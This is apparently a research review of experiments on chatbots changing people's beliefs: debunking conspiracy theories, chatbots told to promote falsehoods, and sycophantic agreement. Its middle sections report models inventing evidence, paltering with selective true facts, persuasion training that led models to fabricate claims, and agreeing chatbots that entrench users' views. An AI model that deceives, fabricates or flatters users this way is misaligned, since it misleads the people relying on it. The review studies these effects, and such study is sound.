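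None of the eight versions varied how certain the chatbot sounded. The experiment therefore shows that a chatbot needs to provide evidence and argument to loosen a conspiracy belief, but not whether it should present them with more or less confidence. The statements a chatbot presents as evidence don't have to be true to persuade people. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) used the same method to promote conspiracy theories in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*.

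### Does it matter that the speaker is a machine?

People might accept these arguments because they regard a machine as impartial. Boissin, Costello and colleagues (2025), in *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, told some of their 955 participants that they were talking to an AI and others that they were talking to an expert, but all of them talked to GPT-4o for two rounds. The model also wrote in a more human style for some participants. Neither the label nor the style made a significant difference.

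Many participants believed the deception. Among those told that they were talking to an expert, 45% later described the speaker in terms that implied a human, and 21% suspected an AI. Excluding those who suspected an AI did not change the result. More people dropped out of the expert version (47.5%, against 42.7%), but the result also held when none of the dropouts were assumed to have changed their minds.

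Boissin and colleagues also included 449 people who had no conspiracy theory to offer and instead described another belief that most experts reject. Their belief in it fell by only 5 points, compared with 10 for the conspiracy theories. The woman who blames her headaches on the smart meter would at first have belonged to this group. By the second evening, when she accused the company of knowingly making people ill, she would have belonged to the conspiracy group. Part of the 5-point drop could again be regression to the mean, because both groups heard arguments against their beliefs and no comparison group had an unrelated conversation.

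Belief in conspiracy theories changed more, which is surprising because psychologists have long considered such beliefs harder to change. One explanation is that GPT-4o has plenty of material on the public events that conspiracy theories concern, such as the collapse of the World Trade Center, while many unsupported health beliefs rest on personal experiences the model can't examine, such as headaches. However, participants chose which kind of belief to discuss, so the two groups may also have differed in other ways.

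Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues (2026), a research group in the Netherlands and Germany, concluded in *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs* that chatbots succeed even though knowing the speaker is an AI makes them less persuasive. This suggests that people trust a machine's arguments slightly less than a human's. If so, the chatbot's identity as an AI cannot explain its success.

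Trust still has some influence. When Costello and colleagues pooled three experiments with 2,594 participants, the effect was about 2 points larger for each additional point of trust in AI on a seven-point scale. People with low trust still moved nearly 11 points more than their control group. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, from October 2026, tested one way to damage trust and found that perceived bias made a chatbot less effective at correcting misconceptions. It also made participants less willing to use AI again to challenge their opinions, by 0.2 standard deviations in the stronger of two treatments. This reluctance could matter more in the long run, because a chatbot cannot correct people who have stopped using it.

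### Theories about events in the news

A conspiracy theory that is three days old is a harder test for a chatbot than an old one, because models have absorbed in training the evidence accumulated against old theories over decades. *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (Costello, Rabb and colleagues, 2026) reports two trials, one run within days of the attempt to assassinate Donald Trump in July 2024 and the other about a week after the killing of the activist Charlie Kirk in September 2025. The first had 789 participants, 472 of whom held a conspiracy belief about the shooting, and the second had 1,042 believers.

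Half of the participants had a conversation of at least five rounds with a version of Google's Gemini that argued against their theory. A quarter read a list of 15 checked facts about the event, and a quarter debated cats and dogs. The debunking conversation reduced belief by 7.0 points more than the debate about cats and dogs in the first trial, and by 7.5 points more in the second. It reduced belief by 5.6 and 6.5 points more than the list of facts.

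When almost nothing was known about the man who shot at Trump, Gemini used less factual argument than chatbots had used against older theories. It more often stressed how much was still unknown, asked participants questions and advised them to rely on credible sources. Stressing unknowns is a form of calibration, and participants' belief fell during these conversations. But the researchers didn't randomise the model's tactics, so nobody can tell whether admitting uncertainty helped or whether opinions only a few days old were easy to change. There was hardly any official explanation of the shooting at the time, and the conversation did not increase trust in it.

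In 34 conversations of the Kirk trial, Gemini confidently and wrongly told participants that Kirk had not been murdered, although it had been instructed to correct false beliefs and his death had been in the news for a week. Seven of these participants were believers. The main analysis included them, and leaving them out barely changed the immediate effects.

The follow-up surveys asked about later events, including a second attempt to assassinate Trump, for which police arrested another man two months after the first shooting. Among the 270 believers who returned, the odds of thinking that only a powerful few would ever know the truth about this second attempt were about half as high for those who had been through the debunking conversation as for the others.

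The larger follow-up to the Kirk trial found less evidence that the effect extends to other conspiracy beliefs. Among 872 returning believers, the conversation made no detectable difference to conspiracy beliefs about a shooting at a Latter-day Saints church in Michigan. General conspiracy beliefs were 3.3 points lower, but after Costello, Rabb and colleagues adjusted for who had come back, the difference shrank to 2.3 points and was no longer statistically significant. A second analysis found that about 12% of each person's initial change carried over to beliefs about the church shooting, but this is a correlation that could arise because some people are generally easier to persuade. A debunking conversation may make some people slightly more sceptical of the next theory, but the evidence for this is much weaker than the evidence for its immediate effect.

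### Strong believers and motivated believers

If motivated reasoning protects these beliefs, the people most attached to them should resist most. In *Dialogues on Democracy*, Hopkins, Costello and colleagues (2026) studied 1,802 Republicans who endorsed claims of fraud in the 2020 election, a belief with an obvious political motive. Before the 2024 election, a chatbot argued against the claim each participant endorsed. One version of the chatbot tailored its information to the claim, and the other also appealed to the participant's values. Both reduced confidence in the claim, compared with an unrelated conversation and with a plain statement that the claim was wrong, and their effects did not differ significantly.

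If people deny an election result mainly to protect their political identity, they should find a correction easier to accept when it respects their values. But respecting their values brought no added benefit, and the mechanism study did not find that friendliness helped. Both results count somewhat against the idea that they are mainly protecting their identity.

The strongest deniers' ratings fell the most, but this alone does not show that they were the most persuadable. Someone who starts at 98 has more room to fall than someone who starts at 55, and extreme ratings tend to become less extreme when people rate a belief again, even after a conversation about an unrelated topic. The informative comparison is between strong believers who discussed their theory and equally strong believers who discussed something else.

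In Costello and colleagues' GPT-5.2 experiment, the effect did not vary significantly with how sure people had been at the start. It was somewhat larger among stronger believers in the Kirk trial, and there was no clear difference in the Trump trial. So it is unproven that strong believers change their views most, but they don't seem to change them less.

If people who are more confident in a belief drop by the same number of points as people who are less confident, they have still moved more than Bayes' rule would predict, since falling from 60 to 48 divides the odds by about 1.6, while falling from 95 to 83 divides them by nearly 4. This calculation treats the ratings as real probabilities, which they may not be. Many people probably use 100 to mean "I strongly agree", which would leave them freer to change their answer than if they were literally 100% certain.

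Certainty is also a poor measure of motive, since a person can be sure that aliens landed at Roswell without caring much about it. A better measure is how important people say the theory is to their view of the world, and there are signs that those who rate it as more important are harder to persuade. In the 2024 experiments, Costello and colleagues found significantly smaller effects among these people. The effect was 5.8 points for those at the top of the scale (range 0.3 to 11.4). In the GPT-5.2 experiment, belief fell relative to the control group by 9.8 points among people who rated their theory as very important and by 14.7 points among the rest, although the difference between the two groups could be due to chance.

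In the same experiment, the quarter of participants whose friends and relatives most widely shared their theory lowered their belief in it by 7.3 points more than similar people in the control group, even though having friends and relatives who agree might make a belief hard to give up.

Researchers also ran an experiment on antisemitic conspiracy theories, which involve prejudice as well as factual claims. The experiment was preregistered, meaning that they recorded their plan in advance, and included 1,224 American adults who endorsed such a theory. Claude 3.5 Sonnet argued against the theory and substantially reduced belief in it compared with two control conditions. It also made participants who had started with an unfavourable view of Jews see them more favourably.

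People's prior attitudes affect how they judge a chatbot's answers. In an experiment by Dandan Wang (2026), described in *Countering climate misinformation with large language models*, American adults used ChatGPT to evaluate claims about climate change. Those who already accepted the scientific consensus tended to find both the answers and the claims more credible. Prior attitudes and other personal differences, such as age and familiarity with ChatGPT, mattered more than features of the answers.

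This is compatible with the debunking trials, because people can find a source less credible without ignoring it, as the death penalty experiments showed. A climate sceptic may likewise consider ChatGPT biased and still end the conversation a little less sceptical. The correlation does not show motivated reasoning, since someone who doubts the consensus for any reason has grounds to doubt a source that repeats it.

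The trials are hard to reconcile with the idea that conspiracy theories serve psychological needs so well that evidence can't change believers' minds. They are easier to reconcile with Kunda's version of motivated reasoning, in which people still need a justification that looks objective. A chatbot that rebuts a believer's stated reasons one by one makes that justification harder to maintain, so even a motivated person might have to become less confident. Separating the two explanations would require randomly assigning people a reason to want their theory to be true, which none of the trials did.

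### Demand effects

Participants may also lower their ratings because they have guessed what the researchers want, which psychologists call a demand effect. A conversation about cats does not control for this, because it gives no hint of the desired answer. The chatbot that used no evidence is a better check. It told participants that their theory was false, so they could guess the purpose as easily as participants who were given evidence, yet belief fell by only 3.8 points. Demand effects can therefore account for a few points at most, unless good arguments make people feel more obliged to be polite to the researchers.

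Two other results fit this reading. Ratings did not fall more when Costello and colleagues told participants in advance that the chatbot would try to change their minds. In the 2024 experiments, the lower ratings lasted two months, by which time few people would remember what answers the researchers had wanted. However, the trials measured ratings and stated intentions, not what participants later did. People who had the 2024 conversation were more willing to unfollow accounts that promoted their theory, but they were not significantly less willing to join a protest supporting it.

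### Who takes part

People who answer surveys for money may be less committed to conspiracy theories than those who run conspiracy forums. Participants in the mechanism study did not know when they signed up that it concerned conspiracy theories. Only about 3% of eligible believers in its first experiment left before the final rating, so few quit in anger. But they were paid to stay, and they did not choose to have their beliefs challenged.

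In *Debunkbot Analysis*, Dollman (2025) examined data from DebunkBot, the public version of the chatbot, whose users choose to take part. The site had more than 30,000 visitors in its first months. Most never finished a conversation, and about a third of those who did withheld their data. Users were far more educated than Americans in general, and 68% of those who stated a political leaning were Democrats or leaned that way. The bot attracted many people who were curious about it and probably few of the believers it was built for.

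Among the users whose data Dollman had, 61% became less certain of their theory, 23% did not change and 17% became more certain. The most common pair of ratings, at 9%, was 100 both before and after. There was no control group, so we can't tell how much the chatbot affected these results. Dollman suspects that some users were joking, and notes that the site's invitation to "test your beliefs against an AI" may have encouraged people to resist.

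The debunking trials show what a model can do when someone tells it to disagree, but they don't measure how often an ordinary chatbot would try. People who visit DebunkBot expect an argument, whereas the woman with the headaches expected advice, and the chatbot she asked had no instruction to question her theory.

### How much belief remains

Most participants still leaned towards their theory afterwards. In the original 2024 figures for the first experiment, 27% of treated believers ended below the midpoint of the scale. In the two mechanism experiments, 17% and 23% of those who began above the midpoint were below it after the full conversation. The average rating afterwards was 69.6 in one experiment and 65.9 in the other.

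These averages combine people who changed their minds with people who did not. In the first mechanism experiment, 1,058 participants explained their reaction to a chatbot that used evidence, and 474 of them (45%) gave a second rating no lower than their first. Because the average fall was 11 points, many of the others must have moved considerably further.

The average change is also modest for the amount of evidence, since the chatbot typically presented about 13 specific factual claims. Going from 80.5 to 69.6 divides the odds of the theory being true by about 1.8. Under Bayes' rule, that is the right change for evidence that is 1.8 times as likely if the theory is false as if it is true. Some caution from participants is reasonable, because they had only a few minutes and could not easily check the claims, and a chatbot instructed to promote the theory would have sounded just as well informed.

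When Costello and colleagues asked participants what had or had not persuaded them, those whose belief had weakened mostly mentioned facts and logic that addressed their own claims. Some of the others complained that the chatbot was biased or untrustworthy, a problem that better arguments might not fix. Others said its answers lacked depth or gave too little evidence, and a chatbot with more information about their theory might have persuaded them.

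## Experiments in which a chatbot argues for a falsehood

In a promoting dialogue, researchers instruct a chatbot to argue for a false or unsupported belief. If people can tell strong evidence from weak, it should be easier for a chatbot to talk someone out of a conspiracy theory than into one. In an early experiment, reported in *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI* (2024), 1,192 people rated news headlines before and after GPT-3 called each one true or false and explained why. Discouragingly, the explanations convinced people more when they were deceptive, arguing that a true headline was false or a false one true.

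### The same theories, argued both ways

Costello and colleagues recruited people who were unsure about a conspiracy theory. Comparing how far a chatbot lowers belief among believers with how far it raises it among sceptics would be misleading, because the two groups differ in many ways. They posted three experiments in January 2026 as *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* and added a fourth in a July revision, for a total of 3,996 American adults.

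Each participant named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, and the researchers kept only those who rated it between 25 and 75 out of 100. An automated fact-check classed 91% of the theories as false and 2% as true. The researchers then randomly assigned the chatbot to argue for or against the theory. Except in the third experiment, its instructions let it invent evidence whichever side it argued. They also told it to argue as a confident expert. Participants typically sent four or five messages.

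The first experiment used a version of GPT-4o with its safeguards removed. Belief started at an average of 55. It rose by 13.6 points when the chatbot promoted the theory and fell by 12.1 when the chatbot argued against it, and chance could easily explain the difference in size between the two shifts. Going from 55 to 68.6 multiplies the odds by about 1.8. The debunking chatbot in the mechanism study had divided believers' odds by the same factor.

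In the second experiment, the standard GPT-4o changed people's belief in the theory almost as much as the altered version did, raising it by 11.9 points and lowering it by 12.9. Its safeguards made little difference, because it tried to promote the theory in 97% of conversations, as often as the altered version.

None of the experiments included an unrelated conversation for comparison, because control groups in earlier trials had barely changed. The 26-point gap between the two groups in the first experiment doesn't depend on the assumption that ratings would otherwise have stayed the same, but the sizes of the rise and the fall do. If ratings would have fallen by 2 points anyway, promotion added 15.6 points and debunking removed 10.1.

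The groups also differed in their largest changes, which the averages don't show. In the first experiment, 16% of people in the debunking group moved at least 40 points towards the chatbot's side, compared with 7% in the promoting group. Costello and colleagues suggest that truth may have an advantage when people change their minds drastically. The scale could account for some of the difference, because only people who start at 60 or below can rise by 40 points, and only those who start at 40 or above can fall by that much. Since the average starting point was 55, more participants probably had room for a large fall than for a large rise.

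Participants liked the promoting chatbot better than the debunking one. They rated its arguments as stronger (4.1 against 3.8 out of 5), said it gave them more new information (6.2 against 5.1 out of 10) and found it more collaborative, but no more biased. Trust in AI rose by 0.52 points on a seven-point scale after promotion and by 0.37 after debunking. One sentence in the July revision, about all four experiments combined, reports better ratings for the debunking chatbot, but this conflicts with the abstract and may be a mistake.

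The participants had picked theories they found partly credible, so the promoting chatbot agreed with what they were already inclined to believe, while the debunking chatbot disputed it. A user who judges chatbots by how helpful a conversation feels could therefore prefer the one that misleads her. People who trusted AI more were easier to persuade in either direction, while frequent users of AI were harder to persuade. Political views made no reliable difference.

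### An instruction to be accurate

In the third experiment, with 818 participants, the researchers withdrew GPT-4o's permission to invent evidence. They told it to use only accurate and truthful arguments and to aim for both accuracy and persuasion. A second model with web access scored each factual claim from 0 (false) to 100 (true), and the researchers counted claims below 40 as false.

| | Safeguards removed | Standard GPT-4o | Standard, told to be accurate |
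|---|---|---|---|
| Change in belief after promotion, in points | +13.6 | +11.9 | +4.6 |
| Change in belief after debunking, in points | −12.1 | −12.9 | −11.0 |
| Average accuracy score when promoting | 65.0 | 67.5 | 85.6 |
| Average accuracy score when debunking | 77.2 | 87.0 | 89.9 |
| False claims when promoting | 26.5% | 22.8% | 5.9% |
| False claims when debunking | 11.8% | 4.5% | 4.0% |

The instruction removed about three-fifths of the promoting effect and left the debunking effect nearly intact. It also narrowed the accuracy gap between the two chatbots, with the promoting one scoring only slightly lower.

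Part of the drop came from the 14.8% of promoting conversations in which GPT-4o was told to argue for the theory but made no real attempt to. It often began by listing accurate facts and ended up arguing against the theory, and belief in these conversations fell by 14.4 points. Since the overall average was a rise of 4.6 points, the remaining conversations must have raised belief by nearly 8. The effect of promotion shrank by roughly 7 points between the second and third experiments, so about 4 of those points came from weaker arguments and 3 from the model's failure to argue for the theory.

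Costello and colleagues also compared only those conversations in which the model would have followed either instruction. Promotion was still 3.1 points weaker than debunking, with a range from 0.1 to 6.1. This suggests that the truth has a modest advantage when both sides have to argue accurately, but the evidence is weak because the range nearly includes zero.

The comparison between experiments is also less reliable than the comparisons within them. The researchers gave the accuracy instruction to a new sample instead of assigning it at random, and the new participants' average age was 48, compared with 59 before. The researchers call the third experiment's results exploratory and did not preregister it separately. Still, the new sample responded to debunking about as strongly as the earlier ones, so it was probably not just harder to persuade.

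### True statements that mislead

Even the model told to be accurate made people more confident in theories that were nearly all false. The false claims it still made, a little under one per conversation compared with about three in the second experiment, may have contributed. But belief rose by 5.1 points even in the quarter of conversations with the highest accuracy scores among those in which the model promoted a theory. In the two earlier experiments, belief rose by 10.7 and 11.5 points in the most accurate quarter.

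Costello and colleagues attribute the remaining effect mainly to paltering, which is misleading people with true statements chosen to favour one side. A chatbot promoting the smart-meter theory could truthfully say that the meter emits radio waves, that some people have reported headaches after getting one, and that the power company saves money by not sending anyone to read it. These statements would all pass a fact-check, but they would be just as true if the meter were harmless, so they should barely change anyone's mind.

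Checking claims one by one doesn't reveal the fault, because the fault is in what the chatbot leaves out. The factual sycophant in the formal models misled rational users in the same way.

A model can also slant a summary without leaving facts out. In *JANUS*, Giannouris, Kabir and Ananiadou (2026) gave 12 models sets of six true facts, three in favour of a decision and three against it. Each model summarised the facts twice, once neutrally and once on behalf of an institution with a goal, such as persuading someone to invest. The models nearly always kept the same facts in both summaries, but when they had a goal, most of them moved the favourable facts forward, and all of them used wording that suited the institution, for instance by calling a cost of $8,900 "just $8,900".

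Six facts fit easily into a short summary, so the models had little need to omit any. But a chatbot arguing about the September 11 attacks has thousands of facts to choose from and must omit nearly all of them. *JANUS* also measures only the text, so it can't show how much ordering the facts favourably or adding the word "just" changes readers' beliefs.

### Models that changed sides

In the fourth experiment, 1,272 people each talked to one of four commercial models, which have since been replaced. All four models had their normal safeguards in place and were explicitly allowed to invent evidence.

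| | Change in belief after promotion, in points | Conversations in which it tried to promote | False claims when promoting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | 97% | 40.7% |
| Grok 4 | +20.9 | 94% | 82.1% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | 88% | 88.6% |
| GPT-5.2 | −14.0 | 21% | 3.6% |

GPT-5.2 openly refused in about 16% of conversations and argued against the theory in more than 60%, so people assigned to the version meant to promote the theory ended up believing it less. This shows that a developer can build a capable model that mostly will not promote such a theory, although the experiment can't identify which part of GPT-5.2's training was responsible. The other three models moved people further than GPT-4o had, in conversations about twice as long. Of those three, the model that made the fewest false claims had the largest effect, so the comparison gives no sign that making more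 false claims increases persuasion.

Participants in this experiment also wrote a mock social media post about their theory before and after the conversation, and rated how likely they were to share it. After debunking, the proportion willing to post in favour of the theory fell by 24 percentage points, and the proportion willing to post against it rose by 22. Promotion had much less effect. Willingness to post in favour rose by about 9 points with Claude and Grok, which was not quite statistically significant, and did not detectably change with Gemini.

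Costello and colleagues think people may be more careful in public because sharing a falsehood can damage their reputation. This caution would slow the spread of a theory the chatbot promoted, but it might not help the person who now believes it, since friends can't dispute a belief she never mentions. The posts were also hypothetical, because the researchers thought it unethical to have people publish conspiracy theories.

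### More claims, fewer of them accurate

A chatbot promoting a conspiracy theory usually has little good evidence to use, whereas on political questions both sides can find some. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 19 models try to persuade 76,977 British adults on 707 political issues. They checked 466,769 of the models' claims with an automated method validated against professional fact-checkers.

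The models were most persuasive when told to supply facts and evidence. This instruction moved opinion by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for a plain instruction to be persuasive. Storytelling and appeals to moral values did less well. Models that made more checkable claims were more persuasive, by about 0.3 points per claim, but less accurate. A version of GPT-4o from March 2025 made more than 25 claims per conversation when told to supply facts and evidence, and 62% of them were accurate, compared with 78% under the other instructions. It was also 3.5 points more persuasive than a version from August 2024, but its share of accurate claims was about 12.5 percentage points lower.

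These results could mean that falsehoods persuade, or that a model producing many claims quickly runs out of true ones. Hackenburg and colleagues favour the second explanation. Once they accounted for the total number of claims, inaccurate claims had no additional association with persuasion. Telling one model, Llama 3.1 405B, to fabricate information also did not make it more persuasive, but this was a weak test because the instruction raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points.

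The accuracy instruction probably weakened the promotion of conspiracy theories so much because there are few true claims to replace the false ones. This could happen even if falsehoods add nothing to persuasion. Someone arguing for a higher minimum wage can replace an invented statistic with a real one, whereas someone arguing that the Moon landings were faked mostly can't.

Listeners do not seem to filter out inaccurate claims themselves. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared models with human persuaders, including debaters who had reached at least the semi-finals of major international competitions. The models beat the debaters by 4.6 points. Their advantage over the best human group disappeared when the researchers made them write at human length and speed, which cut their checkable claims from about 37 per conversation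 to 12. Listeners' sense that their partner had lied or made things up was almost unrelated to the share of the partner's claims that were inaccurate (a correlation of 0.05). Their feeling of having learned a lot was as strongly associated with inaccurate claims as with accurate ones.

Training a model to change people's minds could lead it to fabricate claims even if the company training it never asked for that. In *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026) trained two small models to act as prosecutors in historical London trials. The models had a fixed list of evidence and were rewarded mainly for how far they moved a juror towards conviction. When the juror initially put the chance of guilt at 10%, fabricated claims rose from about one per trial to more than six. The models fabricated less when the juror was less sceptical, starting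 at 50%. The juror was also a language model, and people might have been harder or easier to fool.

### Confident wording

These experiments mostly vary what a chatbot says, and leave open how much its tone matters. *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi and colleagues, 2025) offers some evidence on this. Participants earned money for correct answers on a quiz of ten two-choice questions. Some worked alone. Others chatted with a persuader, either Claude 3.5 Sonnet or a person paid for persuading them, who argued for the right answer to some questions and the wrong answer to others.

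| Persuader | Accuracy when arguing for the right answer | Accuracy when arguing for the wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 82.4% | 55.1% |
| Paid human | 78.0% | 62.4% |

People working alone got 70.2% right. Claude helped more than a human persuader when it argued for the right answer and did more harm when it argued for a wrong one. It lowered accuracy slightly more than it raised it, perhaps because people who already get 70% right have more room to get worse. In a second experiment, DeepSeek v3 was more persuasive than the human persuaders only when it argued for wrong answers. Both models' advantage shrank over the ten questions as participants caught them giving bad advice.

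Liu and colleagues then looked for features of the messages that might explain Claude's advantage. Claude used more words of complete certainty, such as "absolutely" and "definitely", than the human persuaders did, and people were more likely to follow persuaders who used more of them. Claude also used fewer hedges, such as "maybe", but hedging did not predict whether people followed the advice. If tone works this way, removing words of complete certainty from a chatbot's answers would help users more than adding hedges.

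That inference rests on word counts, which cannot show what caused the effect because the experiment did not assign wording at random. The comparison of models with debaters, which did not randomize wording either, suggests otherwise. Its models used fewer words of certainty and fewer hedges than the humans did, and adjusting for these differences did not reduce the models' advantage. The difference in tasks may explain the disagreement. A short exchange about a trivia question leaves little room for evidence, so a confident tone may matter more, whereas a model that sends 300 words at a time on housing policy can rely on the number of claims it makes.

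### How long a promoted belief lasts

Everyone whose chatbot had promoted a theory received a correction before leaving the experiment. They first read that the AI might have used false or fabricated information, and confirmed that they understood. They then talked to a new copy of GPT-4o, which had the full transcript and rebutted the false claims one by one. In the first experiment, belief fell by 19.2 points and ended 5.8 points below its level before the promoting conversation. In the second, it ended 3.2 points below that level. One participant's belief that the government sprays chemicals from aircraft to control behaviour rose from 49 to 99 after the promoting conversation and fell to 10 after the correction.

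The correction more than undid the promotion's effect, but belief fell further among people whose chatbot had argued against the theory from the outset, ending 12.1 and 12.9 points below its starting point. Some of the promotion's effect may have persisted, or a conversation that rebuts particular claims may reduce belief less than one aimed at the whole theory.

The students in the firefighter experiment were harder to correct, but they had learned only that the cases were fictitious, while these participants also heard counterarguments. The participants also had little time in a five-minute chat to develop their own explanations.

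Unlike the participants, someone who has believed a chatbot for months may have built her own explanation, noticed events that seem to fit it, told her family and perhaps acted on it. Nobody tells her that the chatbot misled her, and it may go on agreeing with her. The announcement also made it obvious to participants which answer the researchers now hoped for and gave them an excuse for having been wrong. The experiments therefore show that a chatbot promoting a falsehood for a few minutes does not by itself produce a belief that resists correction, but they provide little evidence about beliefs people have held for much longer.

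For the same ethical reason, no one knows how long an uncorrected conspiracy belief would have lasted. Changes in political opinion, which researchers can leave uncorrected, fade. In the 2025 study of 19 models, between 36% and 42% of the effect of talking to GPT-4o remained after a month. In the comparison with debaters, Hackenburg and colleagues contacted people again five to ten months later and found that the models' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. But a regular chatbot user may hear the same argument again long before the effect of the first conversation fades.

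### Instructed persuaders and honest mistakes

An effect of 12 or 14 points is a poor estimate of how much an ordinary error changes a user's belief, because these chatbots were told to promote a theory. A chatbot with that instruction chooses all its arguments to support one side, keeps going when the user objects and, in most of these experiments, is allowed to lie. An honest chatbot that makes a mistake mixes a false statement with many true ones and has no reason to hide the evidence against it.

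Lying and error are harder to separate inside a model than in the design of an experiment. Wei and colleagues showed models they had trained as prosecutors some of the models' own fabricated claims and asked whether each was true. The models became worse at recognising the fabrications as training went on, and did worse still when asked in the middle of the argument. Some of what looks like lying may therefore be error that training for persuasion has encouraged.

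A sycophantic chatbot falls somewhere between the two. Nobody told the chatbot that invented the Danish study to convince the woman with the headaches that smart meters are dangerous, but her own suspicion could have given it a side to argue for. Her case also differs from these experiments in ways that could make the effect larger or smaller. She was asking for advice rather than debating, she could return every evening, and each reply would have contained fewer arguments.

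Costello and colleagues told their chatbots to sound like confident experts in every condition, so their experiments cannot show whether the same falsehoods would have persuaded people less if the chatbots had honestly expressed doubt. In conversations where the model followed its instructions, telling it to be accurate cut the share of false claims to about a quarter of its former level, but nearly two-thirds of the persuasive effect of arguing for the falsehood remained.

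## Experiments in which a chatbot agrees with the user or is left to its defaults

People who want advice usually talk to a chatbot that nobody has told to argue for a position, but it can still end up agreeing with them. Researchers have studied this both by instructing a chatbot to agree with each participant and by leaving it to its defaults, and their results conflict. In some experiments, people became more certain or more extreme. In the experiment that covered the widest range of decisions, people's choices moved away from their initial inclinations.

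### Agreement and conviction

Rathje, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*, ran three experiments with 3,285 people in total. In the first, 1,083 Americans rated their support for gun control and their certainty, had a short conversation with GPT-4o, and rated both again (described by Hedrih, 2026, in *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are "better than average"*). The researchers told the chatbot to validate the views of one group and challenge those of another. A third group talked to the chatbot when it had no such instruction, and a control group talked to it about owning cats and dogs. The second experiment repeated this with GPT-5 on abortion, immigration and universal healthcare.

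The agreeing chatbot made attitudes more extreme by 2.68 percentage points and raised certainty by 4.04, according to figures that Iyer (2025) quotes in *What Research Says About 'AI Sycophancy'*. The challenging chatbot made attitudes 2.28 points less extreme than in the control group and also lowered certainty. Contrary to the researchers' prediction, GPT-4o without instructions did not significantly increase extremity. The agreeing chatbot's effects are small compared with the 12 to 14 points by which GPT-4o raised belief in conspiracy theories when told to promote them. However, the scales differ, and people who already hold a view have less room to move further towards it.

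The effect of being challenged is consistent with the debunking trials. In *Understanding and Supporting Online Discussion with Opinionated Chatbots* (2026), too, a chatbot that opposed people's opinions shifted those opinions more than the other chatbots did, though people trusted it less. However, an exploratory finding from conversations with 336 participants in *A Crowdsourced Study of ChatBot Influence in Value-Driven Decision Making Scenarios* (2025) suggests that people with extreme views may become more entrenched when a chatbot disagrees with them.

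In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) studied quarrels between people, in which one side can be clearly at fault, whereas opinions on gun control have no correct answer to check them against. In two experiments, 1,605 participants imagined being someone whom Reddit users had judged to be in the wrong, and read a reply that either endorsed or criticised what that person had done. In a third, 800 people recalled a real conflict of their own and discussed it for eight rounds with a chatbot that either endorsed or criticised their actions. The table shows the difference that agreement made, on scales from 1 to 7.

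| Experiment | Feeling of being in the right | Willingness to repair the relationship |
|---|---|---|
| Imagined conflict, with the style of the reply varied | +2.04 | −1.45 |
| Imagined conflict, with the supposed source varied | +1.53 | −1.03 |
| Real conflict, live conversation | +1.04 | −0.49 |

Participants also wrote to the other person in the conflict. About 75% apologised or admitted fault after a critical reply from the chatbot, compared with 50% after an agreeing one. The agreeing replies were less likely to include the other person's point of view, which may partly explain the difference.

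The live experiment comes closest to ordinary use, and its agreeing chatbot endorsed people's actions about as often as leading commercial models do. But the experiment compared it only with a chatbot that disapproved. The published percentages imply that people rated themselves at about 5.2 after agreement and about 4.2 after disapproval. If people normally rate themselves at 5.2 before discussing their own quarrel, the disapproving chatbot produced the whole difference. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that they had no neutral group, and add that people often took neutral replies as approval.

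It is also unclear how many of the people in the live experiment were wrong. According to the paper's 2025 preprint, the researchers asked for ambiguous conflicts with fairly low stakes, so that opinions could change and nobody would be distressed. Some participants who became convinced that they were right may well have been right.

### Tone, labels and facts

In Cheng and colleagues' experiments, a chatbot's agreement had much the same effect on people's judgments whether its reply was warm and human-like or neutral and machine-like. Reminding people that they were talking to a machine did not weaken the effect either.

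Telling people that the reply came from an AI instead of another person did not change its influence either, although they trusted the supposed AI less and rated its advice as worse. An AI label is a simple calibration behaviour, because it gives people a reason to adjust how far they believe a message. Agreement had a stronger effect on people who considered the adviser objective, and participants often described the agreeing chatbot as "objective" or "fair".

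The facts a chatbot supplies seem to influence people's views more than its tone does. In Rathje and colleagues' third experiment, 1,183 people talked to GPT-5, Claude or Gemini. Some of the agreeing chatbots supplied facts and others only validated, and the researchers divided the challenging chatbots in the same way. When the chatbots supplied facts, people who heard agreement ended up with more extreme views than people who heard a challenge. Without facts, there was no such difference. Validation mainly made the conversation more enjoyable.

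The comparison does not show how much of the gap came from agreeable facts making people more extreme and how much from unwelcome facts making them less extreme. Still, it suggests that removing every compliment from a chatbot's replies could leave most of the effect on attitudes in place. If its facts are accurate, such a chatbot resembles the factual sycophant in the formal models.

### A number puzzle with GPT-5.1

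Batista and Griffiths predicted that examples based on a user's own guess would make the user more confident but no closer to the truth. They tested this with a version of the 2-4-6 puzzle in which the rule was that all three numbers are even. Each of the 557 participants made three guesses at the rule and rated how likely each was to be right, from 0 to 100. Between guesses, GPT-5.1 gave them another sequence.

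| How the chatbot chose its sequences | Participants who found the rule | Average change in confidence, in points |
|---|---|---|
| From a fixed list of random even numbers | 29.5% | −56.8 |
| To contradict the participant's guess | 14.1% | −20.6 |
| To fit the participant's guess | 8.4% | +9.5 |
| No instruction (default GPT-5.1) | 5.9% | +5.4 |

All the sequences in the first three rows obeyed the true rule. If someone guessed "increases by 2", for example, 8-10-12 fit the guess and 2-8-14 contradicted it. People who used the default chatbot did about as badly as those whose chatbot was instructed to confirm their guesses, and both groups became more confident.

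The advantage of random sequences is large, but the result of the comparison the researchers had planned in advance was less clear. They had predicted that people would find the rule less often with fitting sequences than with contradicting ones. The difference was 5.7 percentage points in the predicted direction, which could be due to chance (*p* = 0.143). People found the rule less often with the default chatbot than with the contradicting one, by 8.2 points, but this difference was significant only on the planned one-sided test. The comparison of the default chatbot with random sequences was exploratory, but the gap of nearly 24 points is very unlikely to be due to chance.

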